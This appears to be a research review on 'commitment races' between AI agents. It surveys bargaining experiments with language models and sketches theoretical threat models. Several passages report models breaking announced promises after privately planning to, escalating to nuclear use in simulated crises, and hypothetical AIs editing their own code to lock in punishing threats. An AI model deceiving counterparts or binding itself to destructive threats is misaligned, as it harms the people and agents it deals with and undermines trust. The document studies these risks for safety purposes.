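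The agents' programs analyzed the opponent's code most in the first set of rounds and much less after that, when they relied more on how the opponent had behaved. This drop doesn't show that the agents saw an advantage in staying ignorant. In a demand game, a program that ignored its opponent's code would be making a blind commitment, but here it could respond to the opponent's earlier moves and adjust over ten rounds.

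Analyzing code may also have been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that it was so unreliable in a 2013 open-source tournament that the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models have made it easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. But nobody had written those programs to mislead a reader, as an agent might if it wanted to fake a commitment.

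*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. It comes closer to a dispute over shares, because a dictator game is about dividing a sum. In the usual version, however, one player alone decides the division, so the players' demands can't conflict.

### Models told that the other side must yield

Chicken comes much closer to a commitment race, because each player wants the other to give way. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 379 Chicken scenarios among its 1,535 high-stakes situations based on simple games. In one condition, a model read that the other party had signed a binding contract to take the cooperative action, which in Chicken means swerving.

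In tests of six models across all the games, the contracts raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by only 3 percentage points, from 62%. A mediator raised it by 31 points. This condition only told a model that a respected expert recommended the cooperative action, so much of the gain may reflect a willingness to follow advice.

In Chicken, the contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%. When the other party had only sent a message saying it would swerve, the rate rose to 26%. The models went straight more often when they had a stronger assurance that the other side would yield.

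Enforcing these contracts would have prevented every crash, since both drivers would have had to swerve. But the contracts existed only in the prompts. Each model was told that the other driver had to swerve, with no mention of the same restriction on itself, and the researchers then combined the two choices. The result resembles an encounter in which each agent wrongly believes the other has bound itself to give way, rather than a collision between two commitments.

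It provides some evidence about how models treat a counterpart that can't resist. The same model played both sides, so a crash rate of 38% means that models went straight in between 38% and 69% of their choices. A driver that cared only about its own payoff would always go straight in this situation, but the models didn't in at least 31% of their choices.

In Kokotajlo's terms, this tests whether models are bullies but not whether they are cowards. A commitment race also requires agents to give way to a counterpart that has bound itself to going straight, and none of the contracts bound a player to do that. Reversing the contracts would be an easy way to test whether models give way. If they usually swerved, they would reward aggressive commitments, but if they often went straight anyway, such commitments would be less attractive and more dangerous.

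### Models trained to care about harmless threats

Another kind of commitment changes how an agent responds to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward something harmless. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing. The company threatens to pay for damaging rumors about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

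The models' default behavior made this hard to test. In early trials, some seemed never to give in to any threat, which would make the goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made the responses more varied and told the models to resist pointless threats. The rate at which the models gave in is therefore weak evidence of what they would do without these instructions.

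The simplest of the four methods was to explain the surrogate goal in a prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they trained it further on examples. The third used separate prompts for three steps: the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. In the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the translating.

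Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method did almost as well, and simple prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, and the models had a chance to prevent it. The three-step method changed their choices by no more than about 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed them by more than 10 when the models answered without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the researchers had three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

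Separating the steps partly addresses the worry that agents will take more risks when conflict becomes less harmful. The model that decides whether to give in has no information that the threat is harmless, so that information can't lead it to take more risks when it responds. But an agent that knows it has a surrogate goal might still make larger demands earlier in the negotiation, before it receives a threat.

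The study also had no actual agent on the other side, so it couldn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Their models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current systems, so newer models might need less elaborate methods.

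### How much of the evidence concerns shares

In three of these studies, the environment enforced the commitments. Those three used 10 games in total, counting the Prisoner's Dilemma three times and the shared pool twice, and all 10 have an outcome that both sides prefer to what they would get by acting selfishly. In the legal-contract study, 520 of the 1,535 scenarios (34%) are Chicken or a similar game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Those 520 scenarios and the 101 threats are the only evidence here about disputes in which one side wants the other to give way, and no agent in either case faced a counterpart that was actually bound.

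| Study | What enforces the commitment | Who decides when it starts | Could two commitments conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The environment | The agents, by all accepting a plan | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The rules of the game | The players, after a vote | No |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The computer running the programs | The researchers, who collect both programs together | Not over shares |
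| Cobben and colleagues | Nothing, since it exists only in the prompt | The researchers | No, all the contracts require cooperation |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Training or added instructions | The researchers | No, there is only one agent |

The success of contracts and voluntary plans in these studies is good evidence that agents can use commitments to escape a social dilemma. It is only weak evidence that they would avoid a race to commit, because no agent could hurry to bind itself before its counterpart did.

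### An experiment that could produce a race

Two AI agents would negotiate over how to divide 100 hours of computing time that each needs to complete a task. Each enters the negotiation at a random moment in a 100-minute period, without knowing when the other enters. It can then check a public register, bind itself to a demand, or wait. The environment enforces every commitment, and neither agent can withdraw one. A commitment appears on the register only after a delay that the experimenter chooses.

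Once all commitments are visible, any agent that hasn't bound itself names its demand. Payoffs then follow the rules of the Nash demand game. In some versions, a collision would also take away time each agent already had.

For comparison, suppose both agents follow a simple rule. Each checks the register on entering, binds itself to 60 if the register is empty, and takes 40 if it finds a demand for 60. The agents collide whenever they enter within one delay of each other.

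| Delay in minutes | Chance of a collision | Average hours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49 |
| 10 | 19% | 40.5 |
| 30 | 51% | 24.5 |
| 50 | 75% | 12.5 |

Without the device, two agents that always split the time evenly would get 50 each. A careful agent could also improve on the rule. Suppose the delay is 10 minutes and the counterpart is a script that follows the rule. As in the earlier example with a 10-day delay, an agent that enters at the start does better by binding itself to 60 than by waiting. An agent that enters at minute 90 and finds an empty register is certain to collide if it binds itself, because the script has either made a commitment that isn't visible yet or will make one before it sees the agent's. Binding and waiting are equally good for an agent that enters at minute 50. Testing agents against this script would show whether they understand the delay or just bind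 themselves whenever they can.

The experiment would need several control conditions. In one, agents would have no commitment device. In another, they could announce demands but not bind themselves to them. In a third, commitments would be binding but hidden until the end, so committing early couldn't influence the other side. If agents committed as quickly in this third condition as they did when commitments were visible, the advantage of moving first wouldn't explain their speed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the Nash demand game and two versions of Chicken without binding commitments, which could serve as a model for the first condition.

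A test should have each agent bargain with copies of itself, with other models from the same developer, and with models from different developers. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 13 percentage points. But coordination rose by 6 points in the game where players prefer different meeting points, because copies of the same model often both insisted on their own favorite. Two copies may reason identically and still fail to coordinate, so a test with copies alone could overstate the danger.

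Experiments also need to vary the instructions. Adding numerical payoffs to the legal-contract study's scenarios made models more self-interested in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and lowered the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by about 11 points. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a supply-chain bargaining experiment, is a useful precedent because it separates the effects of a model's capability, its developer and its prompt, and its prompts explain the game but not the best strategy. With 1,000 encounters in each condition, researchers could estimate a collision rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points.

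Some agents should play many rounds, since people in Poulsen's experiment needed practice to see the advantage of committing without looking. Researchers could also change the rule used by Zhu and colleagues so that each proposal binds the agent that makes it, even if no one else accepts. Learners could then experience millions of collisions, which would show whether training removes the problem or makes agents more aggressive.

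### Results that would count for and against a race

The clearest evidence for a race would be that agents commit sooner when others can see their commitments than when the register is hidden, and then do worse than pairs without a commitment device. The evidence would be stronger if they demanded more than half, still made incompatible commitments after many rounds, and did both with partners from several developers. If they also declined a free look at the register when the other side could see them looking, this would support DiGiovanni's argument that looking first can be a disadvantage.

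The prediction of harmful races would look much weaker if agents instead checked the register, accepted what was left when they found a commitment, and held back when an empty register was suspicious. It would also look weaker if they all quickly committed to demanding 50, since their demands would be compatible.

Collisions alone wouldn't show a race. If they were just as common with a hidden register, agents would be colliding for some other reason, such as different ideas of fairness. Repeating the experiment with a resource that one side can only partly use would help identify this cause. If agents from different developers made compatible demands in the symmetric version but conflicting ones in the lopsided version, giving them more time would help little unless they used it to agree on a standard.

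Varying the length of the delay would provide another test, since agents that understand the risk should stop committing once the delay is long enough. If they keep committing and collisions keep rising, they are probably misjudging what the other side can see. Developers might be able to correct that through training, but agents that judged the risks accurately and still collided would need different incentives.

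## What models' demands, promises and threats show when nothing binds them

Few experiments have let AI agents bind themselves to a demand, but researchers have often tested how much language models ask for, whether they do what they announce, and how they respond to threats. All three would matter in a race to commit, because modest demands seldom conflict, an agent that reliably does what it announces has less need for a binding device, and an agent that gives in to threats gives others a reason to make them. So far, models have mostly asked for little, broken many of their promises and refused to make concessions in simulated crises, although the last two results depend heavily on how researchers set up the tests.

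### How much models ask for

The broadest evidence on demands comes from Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers. Its 38 games include a Nash demand game over 100 tokens. Each pair played it for ten rounds and could see all earlier choices. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played with copies of themselves and with each other. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against simple scripts.

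When different models bargained with each other, their average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51% of the total. In the Nash demand game, Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. At these averages, two models at the top of the range would together ask for 2 tokens more than the 100 available, while two of Anthropic's would leave at least 18 unclaimed.

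Two models that each average 50 can still make incompatible demands, however. If each demands 20 or 80 at random, with equal odds, both will demand 80 in about a quarter of their rounds. Researchers would have to count individual rounds to find out how often models choose an even split or make incompatible demands, and they can do so because Affonso has published the full data. The first round would be the most informative, because after that each model has seen the other's demand.

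How often a model cooperates may be a poor guide to how much it demands in bargaining. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concluded that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits, though Anthropic's strongest models cooperated often and demanded fairly little.

The models were also cautious in Chicken. Affonso's index of risk-taking, which reflects how often a model goes straight, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. If two such models chose independently, they would crash in less than 1% of rounds. But such caution can tempt the other driver to commit to going straight. Models in the earlier experiment went straight more often after reading that a contract bound the other side to swerve.

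### Copies and mixed pairs

Agents from different developers might clash more often than copies of one agent, but most of the evidence is about whether agents cooperate, not the shares they demand. In Affonso's comparison, most models cooperated with other models about as much as they did with copies of themselves, or less.

One uncooperative model can lead otherwise cooperative models to defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in every combination. The larger models always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they played copies of themselves or each other. When any of them played the smallest model, which usually defected, both soon defected.

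In a game where each player prefers a different meeting place, the outcome depended on which seat a model occupied rather than which model it was. Even an arbitrary shared habit could prevent collisions. But the favored option was also the first on the list, so the models may simply have picked the first item. That habit would no longer prevent collisions if two agents saw the options in different orders.

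*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models in games where each was told only that its counterparts were running the same model. In two-player games, two models consistently did better than the standard prediction for players who can't coordinate. Most of the others beat that prediction only in some games, and results were much worse in teams of four or more.

Playing with a copy may help because a model expects the copy to choose as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy if the stranger's choices were equally correlated with their own. Agents from different developers might therefore moderate their demands for the same reason copies would, if each had good evidence that the other reasoned similarly.

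### Agents built to maximize their gains

Other kinds of agents bargain much harder. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded colored chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colors, ranging from 10 cents to a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades until each had made three offers.

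The researchers compared 216 people with two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs that estimated what the others would accept, updated those estimates after each response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often rejected, but their groups achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum possible gains. The language models made generous offers that were usually accepted. People's offers were closer to an even split of the gains and were rejected more often. In the three-color version, the best language-model groups achieved 62% of the maximum and the human groups 59%.

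The Bayesian agents resemble the bullies and cowards in Kokotajlo's argument. Each accepted any trade that left it better off and assumed the others would too. Their aggressive offers succeeded partly because an agent lost only a turn when its offer was rejected. An agent whose binding demand was rejected would lose everything, so agents designed this way might ask for less if they couldn't try again.

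Each group contained only one kind of agent, so the experiment didn't test how much a Bayesian agent could take from a generous language model.

### Whether models do what they announce

An agent that can't bind itself can still announce what it will do, but two related studies suggest that others usually can't rely on such announcements. If they could, agents could often settle disputes without a binding device.

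*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six single-round games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it had supposedly promised in public and what the other players had promised, then let it choose its action privately. On average, the models broke the promise 56.6% of the time.

The models broke promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without reducing the group's welfare, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. In most cases, their written reasoning didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

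This may overstate how lightly models treat their own promises, because the researchers wrote the promises for them. The prompts also told the models to maximize their payouts, and breaking a promise had no later consequences. Still, a counterpart that wants to rely on an announcement under such conditions has good reason to ask for a binding commitment.

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Lie* (2026), models made their own announcements. Groups of five played the same kinds of games for ten rounds. In each round, every model privately planned its action and announcement, announced an action when its turn came, and then chose what to actually do. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

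The table gives the range for groups made up of copies of one model.

| Model | Lowest share of broken announcements | Highest share of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hardworking member | 62%, in a game where one player must bear a cost or everyone loses |
| GPT-5.2 | 15%, in the same effort game | 97%, in a game where diners split a bill equally |
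| Llama 4 Maverick | 10%, in a game where overfishing empties a shared lake | 99%, in a game where a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group goes |

In the games where models broke the most announcements, they had already described the break in their private plans more than 90% of the time. This is compatible with the finding that models seldom acknowledged breaking promises. In *When Agents Lie*, each model was prompted to plan what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

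Models sometimes break their word without trying to exploit anyone. In the bill-splitting game, each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone does better if they all order the cheap one. The Llama models usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited everyone. The GPT-5.2 models broke their word almost as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one.

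Experience made some models more honest. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of this game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. A model in a single high-stakes dispute would not get this practice.

### When one side believes announcements and the other doesn't

Llama earned less than the other models when they played the bill-splitting game together. One Llama model averaged 0.82 per round with four GPT-5.2 models, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four Claude models, which averaged 2.62. Llama behaved as though the others' announcements were commitments. When they announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama ordered it too, but they then ordered the expensive one.

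The gap between models didn't close over ten rounds. It grew when Llama announced last, after receiving all the other announcements, because it relied on them. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 models had no such gap, since both always ordered the expensive dish. Both usually announced the cheap dish at first, but by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive one. The gaps between models were much smaller in the five other games.

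In a dispute over shares, an agent that believes every announcement will give in to a demand its counterpart would have dropped, while one that dismisses them all may hold out against a counterpart that really is committed. Agents could avoid both mistakes if they had a reliable way to tell a binding demand from a bluff. But if one developer's agents looked for evidence that a demand was binding and another's relied on words alone, a pair with one of each could still make these mistakes, even if both agents wanted a deal.

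### What announcements can still do

Messages can change behavior even when nobody has to keep a promise. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games, including a version of Chicken, with copies of themselves. In half the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round.

Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The drop was largest in Chicken, at 52 percentage points. Messages also made the agents more cooperative and raised their average payoffs in every game.

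The Chicken results show that copies can coordinate badly when they can't communicate. In about 86% of the pairs of Qwen models, both players insisted in one round, both yielded in the next, and so on for all ten rounds. Because they reasoned alike, they crashed every second round.

The study measured whether agents kept repeating an action, not whether they did what they said they would. An agent that promised to swerve and went straight every time would count as perfectly stable. Messages also affected Qwen and Granite much more than Gemma and Falcon, and in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made the agents significantly less stable.

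So models can break many promises and still benefit from talking. Messages may help two agents settle into a pattern that suits both, but they are less likely to help when the agents want different outcomes and each can gain by misleading the other, as in a dispute over how to divide something.

Talking also reduced conflict in a game about attacking first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of models chose each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A model did best if it attacked alone and worst if only the other model attacked. Attacks ended 65% of games without messages and 42.5% of games with them. When the models knew there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

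Nearly all the attacks in the games with an unknown end came in the first period, and the models often explained them as a precaution against being attacked. This resembles a commitment race, where each side acts early because it fears what the other will do. But attacking always protected a model from the worst outcome in that period, whereas a binding demand for 60 in the demand game offers no protection against a counterpart that has made the same binding demand.

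### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied threats in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

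| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Turns in which the model treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

These figures show that the models can use Schelling's ideas about commitment, but not how often they would do so unprompted. Every turn, the instructions required each side to judge whether the other's actions matched its signals and whether it followed through on its threats. The instructions also required a conditional statement of resolve.

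Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but exceeded them 70% of the time at middle levels. This is a poor way to use a commitment, because the unannounced part of an attack can't make an opponent give way beforehand.

The threats seldom worked. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose one of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

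If counterparts in the demand game yielded only 25% of the time, a binding demand for 60 would bring an average of 15, much less than the 40 an agent might get by looking first. A well-informed agent would then have no reason to commit. But the models kept escalating even though escalation rarely made the other side retreat. Agents that combined this persistence with binding commitments could often make incompatible commitments, even though neither had much to gain.

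The rules of the simulation make this result less alarming. Territory shifted toward whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding was usually a way to lose. In some prompts, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. Neither side could bind itself, so a threatened side could always hope that the other would drop its threat.

Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Each pairing played only once, so these games are weak evidence. They suggest that credible threats can lead to restraint or escalation, depending on what each side believes the other is willing to do.

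Deadlines had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a time limit. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that runs up to 1,000. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. But a commitment race also puts agents under time pressure, so a model that seems restrained without a deadline may not stay restrained in such a race.

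### From prompted games to real disputes

Points in a prompt may have little in common with resources an agent needs. A model's request for 40 tokens has no consequences for the model or its user. The model may also recognize a textbook game and repeat a familiar answer. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in the prompts, but didn't do so on a large scale. The strongest models in that comparison completed only one trial against each script in each game.

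Binding commitments could change these habits in either direction. A model that asks for little when it can try again next round might ask for more if its first demand is final, because the other side will have to adapt. It might also ask for less, because if the two sides make incompatible demands, neither can back down. Existing experiments without commitment devices can't show which is more likely.

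The similarity between today's models may not last. Affonso found that models from different developers performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, and suggested that they learned the same logic from similar text. Shared training could also explain why their average demands were fairly close. Later agents that learn mostly from their own negotiations may develop habits that suit different counterparts, as DiGiovanni expects.

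Dispositions already change quickly between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 of Google's Flash models to 56.8% in version 3. Measurements of one generation may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even from the same developer.

Users can also override a model's defaults. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents followed requests to act dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. Qian and colleagues cite a finding by Imas and colleagues that results varied more when people wrote instructions for AI negotiators than when they negotiated with each other directly. Agents based on similar models may therefore still bargain very differently.

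Models that make modest demands by default could encourage users to ask for more. Suppose an agent demands 40 out of 100 by default, but its user can tell it to insist on 60. As in the earlier choice between yielding and a fixed demand, insisting on 60 earns more on average as long as fewer than a third of the other users do it. If a third of users do, both agents demand 60 and collide in one encounter in nine, although no model would have demanded more than 40 by default. Researchers could test this by showing people how the models usually bargain, then letting them write instructions for agents that divide real money.

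## Whether the advantage of committing first grows or shrinks with capability

Today's models may be a poor guide to how later ones will bargain, so it matters how the incentives change as AI systems improve. Some improvements would make committing early more valuable, and others less. The effect also depends on whether both agents improve or only one does. An ability that could prevent collisions does little good if agents acquire it after they have committed.

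### Reasons for the advantage to grow

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons to doubt that the same would hold among AIs.

The simplest reason is that an AI could make a drastic commitment by altering its own code. Kokotajlo contrasts this with Inigo Montoya, a fictional swordsman who couldn't devote his life to revenge on a whim and did so only because his father was murdered. An AI might need only an edit to adopt, for example, a rule of punishing a single offence forever. This reason depends on absolute capability, since any agent that can reliably edit itself can commit this way, whether or not it is ahead of its rivals.

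Kokotajlo also expects AIs to find it easier to make their commitments credible. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world where everybody's dispositions were visible and nobody knowingly acted against their own interests. Someone who became known for always carrying out threats could demand the largest share of any joint gain, or even enslave others. Parfit's remedy was to become someone who visibly ignores threats, because there is nothing to gain from threatening such a person. Greater credibility can therefore help defenders as well as bullies, but it doesn't make either side safe. In Parfit's story, the threatener forgets that the victim has changed, makes one more threat out of habit, and carries it out, killing them both.

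Small improvements in credibility could also do harm that larger ones would undo. Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that agents may commit to threats more often as their commitments become more believable, which may increase total losses from conflict. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, for example, raising the reliability of commitments from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of conflict from 25% to 81% if attempts to commit are easy enough to make.

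Kokotajlo's other reasons depend more on the gap between agents. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human, which gives them less reason to hold back. They may also be able to make more devastating threats, but this helps a bully mainly when the damage is one-sided. In the earlier example, an agent, say A, could get 40 out of 100 by looking first, so a blind demand for 60 had to succeed 67% of the time to be worthwhile, or 83% if both sides also lost 60 in a collision. If only B suffers that extra loss, A's threshold stays at 67%, but B should give way rather than insist on half once it sees a 9% chance that A is bound, rather than 20% without the loss.

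Reputation might also protect AIs less than it protects people. An AI that doesn't expect to live among other powerful agents has less reason to resist threats for the sake of its reputation, so threats against it are more likely to work. Reputation could matter more as AI improves if many developers have similar systems, but less if one system pulls far ahead.

Some human restraint comes from governments. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because the state suppresses it. He also notes that people make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no authority can stop them. Two AIs without such an authority might bargain better than any human and still be in a more dangerous position.

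### Reasons for it to shrink

Greater capability should remove some causes of conflict. Clifton discusses conflicts that arise because agents hide how willing they are to fight or can't bind themselves to peace. For example, two countries might prefer drawing lots for a holy site to fighting over it, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result. Advanced AIs might solve both problems by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and building a successor that enforces a treaty.

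Incompatible commitments are harder to eliminate this way, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with the Cuban missile crisis. Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had been superintelligent, they would still have had to choose among several acceptable settlements that favored different sides. They might also have started with different beliefs about which threats were bluffs.

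Faster verification would help by shortening the time in which both sides can commit without knowing that the other has. Better prediction could also help, since two agents that accurately predict each other's demands can avoid making incompatible ones by mistake. More exact reasoning might slightly weaken the advantage of committing first, since in some models commitment has value only because players aren't fully rational.

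An agent that predicts well can end up with less than one that doesn't. Suppose a simple agent binds itself to taking $9 out of $10 without considering what anyone else will do. A more capable agent predicts this perfectly and takes the remaining $1, because the alternative is nothing. The simple agent gets more because it stopped reasoning sooner. Yudkowsky doubts that this would happen. Under his policy for unfair demands, the capable agent would accept with a probability just below 5/9, so the simple agent would average slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split.

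Under this policy, the capable agent averages about 56 cents, when it could have had $1 by always giving way. The policy can't deter an agent that is already bound, but it might deter that agent's developer, if the developer anticipated it. Another participant in the discussion asked about a young superintelligence that believes most others will simulate it and adapt to what they find. That belief would give it a reason to be stubborn, and it would need some evidence or argument to abandon the belief before it committed.

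Capable agents could also write richer conditional commitments. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which agents whose demands conflict bargain over how to resolve the conflict, then bargain again if that fails. If each round had an independent 20% chance of failure, three rounds would leave less than a 1% chance of conflict. But Torges argues that choosing how to settle a dispute is itself a bargaining problem, since each rule for settling it favors one side. Two agents who disagree about fairness in the first round may well disagree for the same reason in the next two, which would keep the chance of conflict much closer to 20%.

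| Change | What it depends on | Likely effect on the advantage of committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can alter their own code | Absolute capability | Grows |
| Commitments are easier to prove | Absolute capability | Grows for bullies, but defenders benefit too |
| One side can do more harm than it would suffer | The gap between agents | Grows for the stronger side |
| Fewer comparable agents, so reputation matters less | The gap between the leader and the rest | Grows for the leader |
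| Verification is faster | Its speed compared with the speed of commitment | Makes collisions rarer but can strengthen the motive to commit |
| Agents predict each other better | Whether both improve or only one | Shrinks if both refuse unfair demands, but may reward a stubborn weaker agent |
| Agents can write richer conditional commitments | Whether this comes before they bind themselves | Shrinks if it comes early enough |

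### A simple model of deciding and checking

The effect of faster verification depends on how quickly agents commit. As an illustration, suppose A has just bound itself to a demand, and B can see this only after a delay D. Until then, B is equally likely to bind itself at any moment, at an average rate r. In each short interval dt, the chance that B doesn't commit is 1 − r dt. Multiplying these chances over the whole delay gives exp(−rD), so the chance that both end up bound unseen is

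1 − exp(−rD).

The chance depends only on the commitment rate multiplied by the verification delay. At one commitment a day and a delay of one hour, it is about 4%. At a hundred commitments a day with the same delay, it is about 98%, and making verification a hundred times faster brings it back to about 4%.

The last column of the table shows A's expected payoff from demanding 60 out of 100. It assumes that B takes 40 if it sees the demand in time, and that both get nothing if B has already made an incompatible commitment.

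| B's commitments per day | Delay | Chance that both bind unseen | A's average from demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 4% | 57.6 |
| 10 | 1 hour | 34% | 39.6 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 98% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 34% | 39.6 |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 4% | 57.6 |

If A could get 40 by waiting, it should stop committing once the chance of a collision exceeds one third. With a delay of an hour, the chance reaches one third when B commits slightly under ten times a day. A well-informed A would never commit at the 98% chance of collision in the third row, but one that judged B by an older model might. If A thought B was still committing once a day, it would expect to average 57.6 but actually average 0.9. Rapid progress could cause collisions simply by making agents' estimates of each other out of date.

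Faster AI would probably speed up both deciding and checking. If each generation takes half as long as the last to commit and a third less time to check, the product rD rises by a third per generation, and a 4% chance becomes 34% after eight generations. If checking took half as long and deciding a third less time, rD would instead fall by a quarter per generation.

The ability to check commitments may lag behind the ability to make them. An agent may be able to bind itself with a single edit, but its counterpart has to look for other copies, subagents and ways to undo the edit. The agent being checked may also become more complex as the inspector improves. Clifton suggests that running resource-intensive simulations of a very complex civilization might be the only way for outsiders to learn how willing it is to fight.

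However, the model leaves out B's judgment. An AI that can decide in a second still needs a dispute worth committing over and a reason not to wait. If B understands the danger, it may check for an earlier commitment before making its own, or wait until one would have become visible. Greater capability could therefore lower r even as it makes faster commitments possible.

### Which abilities arrive first

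Two agents that can bind themselves, inspect each other and negotiate well may have little to fear from each other, but they could be dangerous for a while if they acquire those abilities in the wrong order. Clifton describes early AIs that can start a destructive conflict but can't yet design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee future conflicts. Such systems might be no better than people at avoiding war.

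Agents might also be able to build more transparent successors but not risk doing so. If building one takes a long time, an agent that tries may fall behind a rival that spends the time growing stronger. Clifton considers this most plausible early on, when several developers' systems are advancing at once.

Being able to commit early needn't be harmful if agents use the ability cautiously. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, an agent can commit to part of its procedure and postpone its demand until it has thought more or learned to make more sophisticated commitments. For example, its developers could put strong norms of impartiality into a specification that others can audit. Partial commitments are safer than locking in a demand for 60%, but they still limit what a successor can do, and two agents may choose incompatible limits.

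### What early systems could pass on

An AI may end up with a commitment that nobody chose. Clifton describes an agent that would rather punish a counterpart forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments. Training might produce similar attitudes by accident. If developers select whichever agent does best relative to its opponents, an agent can gain by lowering its opponents' scores, even if this also lowers its own somewhat.

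AIs may also learn commitments by imitating people, whose norms vary. Torges cites Henrich and colleagues' study of the Ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Among Western university students, averages usually fell between 42% and 48%. Torges treats this variation as a suggestive parallel to AIs that learn different rules from different training.

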